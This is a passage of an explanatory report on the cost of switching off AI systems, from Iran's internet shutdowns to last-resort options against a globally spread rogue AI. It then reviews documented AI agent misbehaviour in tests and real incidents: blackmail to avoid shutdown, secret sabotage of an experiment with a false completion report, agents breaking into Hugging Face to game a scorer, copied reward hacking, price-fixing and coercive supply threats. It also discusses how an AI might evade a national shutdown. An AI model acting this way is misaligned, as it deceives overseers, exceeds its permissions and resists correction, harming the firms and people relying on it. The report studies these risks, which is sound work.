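| Telephones | Mobile phones and landlines cut | Unstable at first, with calls from abroad blocked |
| Who could still reach the global internet | Very few people, then newsrooms and some businesses from 16 January | Government systems, newsrooms and chosen individuals, and later some paying businesses |

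In the second shutdown, traffic through Iran's three main operators dropped sharply at about 10:30 a.m. and was close to zero by 3:30 p.m. The operators left their international routes in place but blocked nearly all traffic on them, so officials could make exceptions. Some people had privileged mobile lines, known as white SIM cards. In April the government began selling a service called Internet Pro to approved businesses, and the Chamber of Commerce said that 91,000 holders of commercial cards would be invited to register, according to *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (Factnameh, 2026).

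Everyone else had the National Information Network, a domestic system that Iran had spent more than a decade building. It offered search engines, maps, video, messaging and government websites. A prominent government supporter wrote that banking and ride-hailing apps were all working. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) called that claim false.

The domestic network did have failures. Filterwatch's *Is Iran Bracing for a Repeat of January?* (2026) reports that online services at two large banks failed on 9 March and stayed down for more than a week. Messaging apps and the ride-hailing service Snapp had outages a few days later. When one Tehran resident reported a suspicious vehicle, police said they could not check its number plate because their system was offline.

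People who turned to cash found many ATMs broken or empty. The central bank raised the daily withdrawal limit to 500,000 tomans, about $3. The internet shutdown may not have caused these failures, since the country was also being bombed. Officials blamed the banks' problems on new hardware, while one news outlet reported that a bank had switched off its servers to avoid a cyberattack.

### What the shutdowns cost

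Several Iranian and foreign estimates of the direct cost are close to $40 million a day:

| Estimate by | Cost per day | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's communications ministry | 5 trillion tomans, or about $38 million | The digital economy, including side effects |
| Afshin Kolahi of the Chamber of Commerce | $30–40 million | Direct losses |
| Afshin Kolahi of the Chamber of Commerce | $70–80 million | Direct and indirect losses |
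| NetBlocks, an internet monitor | $37 million | Direct losses |
| Factnameh, a fact-checking group | $41 million | The output of the digital economy |

Factnameh explains its method most clearly. It divided the International Monetary Fund's estimate of Iran's yearly output, $371 billion, by the number of days in a year to get about $1,016 million a day. An official had put the digital economy at about 4% of output, or about $41 million a day.

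This method assumes that the whole digital economy stopped, so it overstates losses at businesses that could still use the domestic network. It also leaves out the harm to businesses outside the digital economy, such as a shop that could no longer advertise online. Nobody has published a detailed estimate of that harm. Kolahi assumed that indirect losses were about as large as direct ones.

At NetBlocks' rate, the 88-day shutdown cost about $3.3 billion, according to Independent Persian. That is about 0.9% of Iran's yearly output. At Kolahi's higher rate, it cost $6.2–7.0 billion, or up to 1.9%. A government that believed it was preventing its own overthrow might easily accept that cost, especially when other people paid most of it.

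Those people lost much more than 1.9% of their income. The communications minister said about 10 million Iranians had jobs that depended on the internet. In January he estimated that internet-based businesses could survive about 20 days offline on average, according to IntelliNews' *Iran's internet traffic recovers 18 days after nationwide shutdown*. The second shutdown lasted more than four times as long. DW's *Iran turns internet back on, but old restrictions remain* (2026) describes women in small towns who had sold dried fruit and handmade clothes online and lost an income their families needed.

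Business also took time to return. Cloudflare (2026), a company that carries a large share of web traffic, found that traffic on 26 May reached only 40% of the year's earlier peak. Many apps were still blocked.

A country richer than Iran would probably lose a larger share of its output in a shutdown, because more of its economy depends on the internet. Iran also kept its electricity, its computers and most of its domestic network. The shutdown is therefore good evidence that a country can survive for months without foreign websites, but not that it could manage without computing.

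### Why the same method might not stop an AI

Iran's second shutdown was bearable because the domestic network kept running. An AI system already on computers inside the country could have continued to place orders or send messages over that network, and its copies in different Iranian cities could have stayed in contact. To stop them, the government would have had to cut the domestic network as well. It did cut that network in January, but began to restore service after about ten days, partly because of the economic damage.

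Exemptions cause a similar problem. If officials exempt a few thousand people, a protest movement still loses most of its ability to organise, but an AI system might need only one exempt computer to reach the outside world.

Satellite connections make internet shutdowns even less effective. In September 2026 Mohammad Hafez Hakami, a deputy communications minister, said that if the satellite internet service Starlink spread widely in Iran, the state would have to cut off electricity in a crisis because it could no longer cut off the internet. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) suggests that he was mainly trying to discourage people from buying terminals. It points out that a power cut would also stop banks, hospitals and water pumps, while terminals with batteries might stay online. Satellite links that help people get round censorship would also make it harder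 to isolate an AI.

### Last resorts against an AI that has spread worldwide

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three ways the United States might counter a hostile AI with copies all over the world: an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons, a shutdown of the global internet, and AI programs built to fight the hostile one. Vermeer chose these measures because they might work worldwide and because the United States might be able to carry them out quickly on its own.

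One of Vermeer's conditions for the nuclear option is that it must do more harm to the AI's ability to reach its goals than to people's ability to survive and keep responding. The same condition is useful for judging the other two options.

Suppose an AI has copies on 100,000 computers and 10,000 engineers are trying to remove them, so there are ten infected computers per engineer. If a shutdown stops 90% of the copies but leaves only half the engineers able to work, there are two infected computers per engineer, and the shutdown has helped. Suppose instead that the copies find other ways to communicate, so the shutdown stops only 30% of them, while 80% of the engineers lose contact with one another. There are then 35 infected computers per remaining engineer, and people are worse off than before.

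At full strength, the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion in space would produce about 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, enough to destroy small components. A metal-sided building without windows would reduce this to about 50 volts, and many data centres are in buildings that give some protection of this kind. Power lines have none, and long wires pick up more energy than short ones. The pulse might therefore do more damage to the power grid that people need than to the AI's computers, although the AI would also need electricity.

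A single nuclear explosion covers only about 100,000 square kilometres at high strength. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the first few for an attack and fire back. Vermeer concludes that if people knew where the AI was running, cutting the power to that data centre or region would probably be better.

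Vermeer describes three ways to attempt a global internet shutdown. The first is to withdraw the messages that networks exchange to show which addresses they can reach. If all the largest carriers did this at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of these carriers are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up its own routes through smaller networks.

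The second method is to shut down the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. Other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. After that, people would struggle to find websites, but an AI that had stored the addresses could still connect to them, so this method could easily hurt people more than the AI.

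The third is to disconnect cables and the buildings where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 such buildings and over 600 undersea cables, in service or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest buildings and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic, but satellites and private lines would remain. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and delete the copies, and organise that work without the internet.

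**AI against AI.** Vermeer imagines one program that would spread through computers and use up capacity the hostile AI needs, and another that would hunt for copies of the AI and delete them. These would do less damage to people's own systems than the other two options, and Vermeer thinks they are more likely to work. The hunter could have whole data centres at its disposal, while the hostile AI might be running on stolen computers. But nobody has built either program. A hunter might be too slow to win if it needed permission for every step, and might become a second system that people could not control if it didn't.

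Vermeer does not consider any of the three reliable, and recommends preventing the situation and planning with other countries before a crisis. The paper assumes an extreme case, an AI that can keep running without human maintenance, which no system can do today. It deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI. The paper gives little reason to doubt that a grocer could switch off a faulty ordering agent.

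### What people can afford to switch off today

The cases support different answers for different steps:

| Step | Main cost | Is it affordable in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one model with another | Months of testing, unless staff have tested a second model in advance | Usually, if the old model can run in the meantime |
| Give the work back to people | Slower work and more mistakes | Usually in food logistics, while the staff and the ordinary software remain |
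| Disconnect one data centre | Lost service for everyone who uses it | Yes, if most users have a second site |
| Cut a country off from the global internet | About 1–2% of Iran's yearly output for 88 days, and ruin for many small businesses | For weeks or months, if domestic services keep working |
| Shut down a domestic network | Interrupted banking, messaging and government services | For days |
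| Shut down the global internet | Severe economic and human harm | Only against a catastrophe, and it might not work |

The second answer is the most likely to change. If AI agents came to run a grocer's stock records and order messages as well as its forecasts, giving the work back to people could take months. If the model running them turned out to be faulty, the grocer would need a second model without the same fault.

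A grocer could make its AI model easier to replace by planning in advance how to leave the model's supplier, as European banks do. It could also send a tenth of its orders through a second model every day to check whether that model's results were good enough.

Keeping people ready may be harder, since the Polish study suggests that occasional practice is not always enough. A firm that held regular drills could at least measure the loss of skill by comparing late deliveries in each drill with those in the drill a year earlier. Managers could then tell whether staff needed more practice before they had to switch the system off.

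## How much AI controls now, and whether it has exploited its position

A firm can switch off an AI system fairly easily if it only makes suggestions, because staff still do the work. Most AI in supply chains still seems to work this way. Some AI agents with more freedom have lied, cheated and broken into another company's computers, but in the best-documented cases none threatened to withhold a service that people depended on.

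### How far firms let AI act

A program may forecast how many yoghurts a shop will sell, recommend an order for a manager to approve, or send the order on its own. Ordinary software already sends orders on its own for some shops and traders.

AI agents have taken over much less. *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience* (Gieger and Metzger, 2026), a World Economic Forum article, says that most supply chains still rely on people to interpret software's predictions and pass decisions between systems, but it gives no count. Metzger works for SAP, which sells software meant to remove those human steps, and had already promoted the idea in *Harnessing AI technology to build autonomous supply chains* (Gieger and Metzger, 2025) while in charge of SAP's supply chain products. SAP benefits if customers think they have a lot left to automate. But it would also benefit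 from telling them that their competitors had already automated, so the claim is somewhat more believable.

Researchers who don't sell software have a similar impression. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) write in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* that firms have mostly used language models for single tasks, such as forecasting demand or deciding what to reorder.

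Gieger and Metzger report that the research firm Gartner expects spending on supply chain software with AI agents to grow from less than $2 billion in 2025 to $53 billion in 2030, nearly doubling every year. But the forecast is weak evidence of how much control AI will have, because a firm could buy the software and still require a person to approve every order.

Gieger and Metzger also describe how control might shift. Staff would first check an agent's proposals, and the software would record their corrections, including things that dispatchers and buyers know but have never written down. As the agent improved, the firm would let it do more on its own. This could make deliveries more reliable, but if the firm then stopped training dispatchers, the best record of their knowledge would be inside a system it might later need to switch off.

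### The beer distribution game

Researchers can use the beer distribution game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, to see how AI agents would order from one another. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each week they decide how much to order from the next firm up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, the players cannot talk to each other, and shipments typically take two weeks. The players try to keep down the total cost of holding stock and filling orders late.

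People tend to forget goods already on their way. Suppose a retailer is 40 cases short and orders 40 extra. A week later those cases have not arrived, so the shelf still looks 40 short and the retailer orders another 40. The wholesaler sees 80 cases of extra demand when the retailer needed only 40, and may overreact in turn. Researchers call this growth in order swings from one supplier to the next the bullwhip effect. The order-up-to rule avoids the retailer's mistake because it counts goods on order.

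Long and colleagues replaced all four players with language models. Their best setup used a small model, Qwen-3 4B, with shared information and limits on what each agent could do. Over 30 games, its average costs were up to 80% lower than those of student teams from 12 university classes. Many older models had costs roughly ten times as high as the students'.

The agents were also erratic. The same model facing the same customers could order sensibly in one game and wildly in the next, and the differences grew over time and at each step up the chain. Asking the model several times and combining its answers did not solve the problem. A spending limit helped, as did extra training on simulated supply chains.

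Students may be too weak a comparison for judging AI ordering agents. *MANGO Arena* (2026) compared three language models with simple ordering rules in a simulated supply chain, in normal conditions and during a fire. The models met at least 94% of customer demand in every game, but in five of six comparisons the chain as a whole scored lower with them than with the rules. One typical retailer agent ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units in successive rounds. It could have bought the same total by ordering 10 or 11 units each round, which would have been much easier for its supplier. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, notes that language models, like people, tend not to fully count goods already on order.

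A grocer that already has the order-up-to rule would lose little by switching such an agent off, at least on this evidence. The greater risk is that many firms might adopt similar agents. Gieger and Metzger warn that organisations using similar data and methods could all turn to the same suppliers or lorries at once.

### Shops run by AI agents

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, have also let agents run real shops. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent chose products, set prices and dealt with customers at a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The first version used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and ran for about a month. Anthropic told the agent to make a profit by buying popular products from wholesalers, but it lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes below cost.

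The second version used newer models, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weekly losses mostly stopped. But the agent still nearly signed a contract to buy onions months in advance at a fixed price, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

Anthropic added a second agent to manage the shopkeeper and stop it from being too generous. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses, so the manager was a poor check on the shopkeeper.

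People kept the controls that would matter most in a dispute. The AI shopkeeper could not pay for anything without going through a person, and people delivered the goods and stocked the shelves.

Andon Labs went further with Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the shop's AI agent received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. The agent handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human employees serve customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). It has made mistakes in employees' schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. At an Andon Labs café in Stockholm, another agent ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, according to the software developer Willison's *Our AI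 started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026). These agents have more authority than most, but their customers can easily shop elsewhere.

### Scores and tactics in Vending-Bench

Vending-Bench 2, also by Andon Labs, tests whether an agent can run a simulated vending machine business for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to take advantage of it. It also has to deal with failed deliveries and refund requests. The score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

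In the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5 set a record with an average of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. That is about 18% of the human estimate, but the comparison is rough because Opus 5 was competing for customers with machines run by two other models.

In a simulated vending competition, Opus 5 invented bids from other suppliers, broke agreements with its competitors and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. The other models were not entirely honest either, and GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

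*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that in other business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in ten. In one run, Fable 5's written reasoning described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but it later considered proposing a cartel.

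Fable 5 also reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated, so it might behave better with real customers. But *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Opus 4.8 seemed to turn down unethical actions to avoid the consequences, so it might cheat in a real business if it expected nobody to check.

All of this would be a serious, mainly legal, problem for a grocer that used such an agent. An agent can lie to a supplier or fix prices whether or not anyone depends on it.

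### Blackmail and sabotage in tests

In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, AI models tried to coerce people. In the best-known example, Claude Sonnet 3.6 threatened to expose a fictional executive's affair to avoid being shut down. Earlier Claude models chose blackmail, sabotage or similar behaviour in up to 96% of test scenarios, Claw Times reports. The threat relied on the executive's secret, so being able to run operations by hand would not have weakened it.

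According to the same report, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, which came out in October 2025, has had a perfect score on these tests. This may be partly because the models recognise the tests. Anthropic did not publish full results for Haiku 4.5 on an expanded version of the tests. In an explanation quoted by Willison, the company said the model often said it thought it was being tested, so it did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real emergency.

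Newer models still misbehave in other scenarios. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new kinds of failure in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one scenario, the leader of a fictional research project had overruled an AI agent's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11 of them. In one run it replaced essential data with zeros, then reported that the experiment had finished normally. Only one of the other 11 models interfered secretly, and it did so once. But all 11 sometimes stopped or changed the experiment without permission and told the team.

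Lynch and colleagues adjusted the scenario until it produced failures, so these rates don't measure how often agents sabotage ordinary work. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini also generated text saying that it might be in a test.

Sabotage of this kind gives an agent no leverage, because the agent makes no demand. It could still be harder for a firm to deal with than a threat. If an ordering agent quietly changed orders it disagreed with, managers would have no reason to switch to their fallback until shops began to run out of stock.

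At least one AI agent has tried to coerce a real person. A man who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected code that the agent had written. According to Lynch and colleagues, the agent then published a personal attack on him, using his reputation to pressure him into reversing the decision. He did not depend on the agent, which had only offered him code he did not want.

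### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest documented case of AI agents attacking a real company began during an evaluation that OpenAI was running in July 2026. The agents had to break into practice software and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but while looking for ways to cheat, some found that they could leave messages for one another in a system they used to install software.

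METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

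The agents were mostly trying to fool the program that scored the test. They had worked out how to produce the hidden data without completing the tasks, but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. They broke into Hugging Face to look for records that might reveal how the scorer worked. METR found that stealing solutions, the motive given in The Decoder's summary of OpenAI's first account, was less important, because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution.

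The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Even so, of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined.

The agents did this harm in pursuit of a test score, and nobody received a demand. But the incident bears on how much an AI system might be able to disrupt. The agents gained access that nobody had given them, so a firm cannot judge the risk from an agent's official permissions alone. They also organised themselves, unlike the agents in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, which did not communicate. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and others gave up their own chance of passing the test to run experiments for the group.

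The attack faded partly because many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access the next day. Agents that handled a firm's ordering would normally run continuously, so people could not count on them to stop by themselves. METR did not study whether the agents would have done more harm in other circumstances.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

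If bad behaviour spreads from one agent to another, many could fail together even though each had passed its own tests. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six leading models. Each agent had to write code to pass a set of tests, one of which was faulty. The rules forbade code written only to get past the faulty test, so an honest agent could either fail that test or report it.

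When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could see one another's earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

Suppose a firm has ten ordering agents, each with a 7% chance of taking a forbidden shortcut. If they act independently, five or more will take it in the same attempt only about once in 3,200 attempts, but there is a 52% chance that at least one will. If the firm's checks accept that agent's work and the other agents can see this, nearly all of them may then copy the shortcut.

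Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. Cheating reached 30% when the honest agents stayed silent and 12% when they warned the others that the test was faulty.

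Handing the work to a fresh agent also reduced cheating. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had not. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. A grocer whose ordering agents had picked up a bad habit might therefore get rid of most of it by restarting them with clean records, but someone would first have to notice it.

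The choice of model made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat marked as accepted. This supports using models from more than one supplier, although a firm would have to test which ones resist copying cheats. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

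Every experiment used programming tasks with a single faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results are a good reason for firms to test ordering agents in groups, but they don't show how often such groups would fail.

### The closest case to exploiting dependence

Firms need different defences against an agent that does harm while pursuing a task and one that deliberately exploits their dependence. Tighter permissions and better monitoring can limit both, but a fallback does most against the second. The cases that involved pressure, concealment or attack compare as follows:

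| Case | Setting | What the AI used | Did the target depend on the AI for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail of an executive | Simulated | A secret | No |
| Sabotage of an experiment | Simulated | Access to the project's files | Yes, but the AI made no demand |
| Attack on a software maintainer | Real | His reputation | No |
| Hugging Face break-in | Real | Stolen access | No |
| Threat to a rival vending business | Simulated | The rival's supplies | Yes |

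The last case comes from a competitive version of Vending-Bench. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off its supplies in order to dictate its prices. Anthropic described the episode in the safety report it published with the model.

The rival was in much the same position as Emerson's home builders with a single lender, except that the AI agent had created the dependence. Andon Labs later saw similar planning by Claude Fable 5, whose reasoning mentioned "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain".

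The target in both cases was a competitor in a simulation. Mythos Preview's target was another AI agent, and the model had been told that only the most profitable agents would keep running after a year. The instructions did not suggest the tactic, so the model came up with it under strong pressure to win. Anthropic said the final version behaved somewhat better in the company's other tests, but Andon Labs had not been able to test that version.

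None of the five cases shows an AI system using people's dependence on it to get something. This is limited evidence of restraint, because the systems had few opportunities to do so. Andon Market's customers can buy everything its agent sells elsewhere, and the blackmail scenario gave the model a secret to use but no essential service to withhold. A more direct test would put an agent in charge of a simulated grocer's orders and tell it that the managers planned to replace it. Researchers could run the test with and without a manual fallback to see whether the agent was more likely to make threats when the grocer depended on it.
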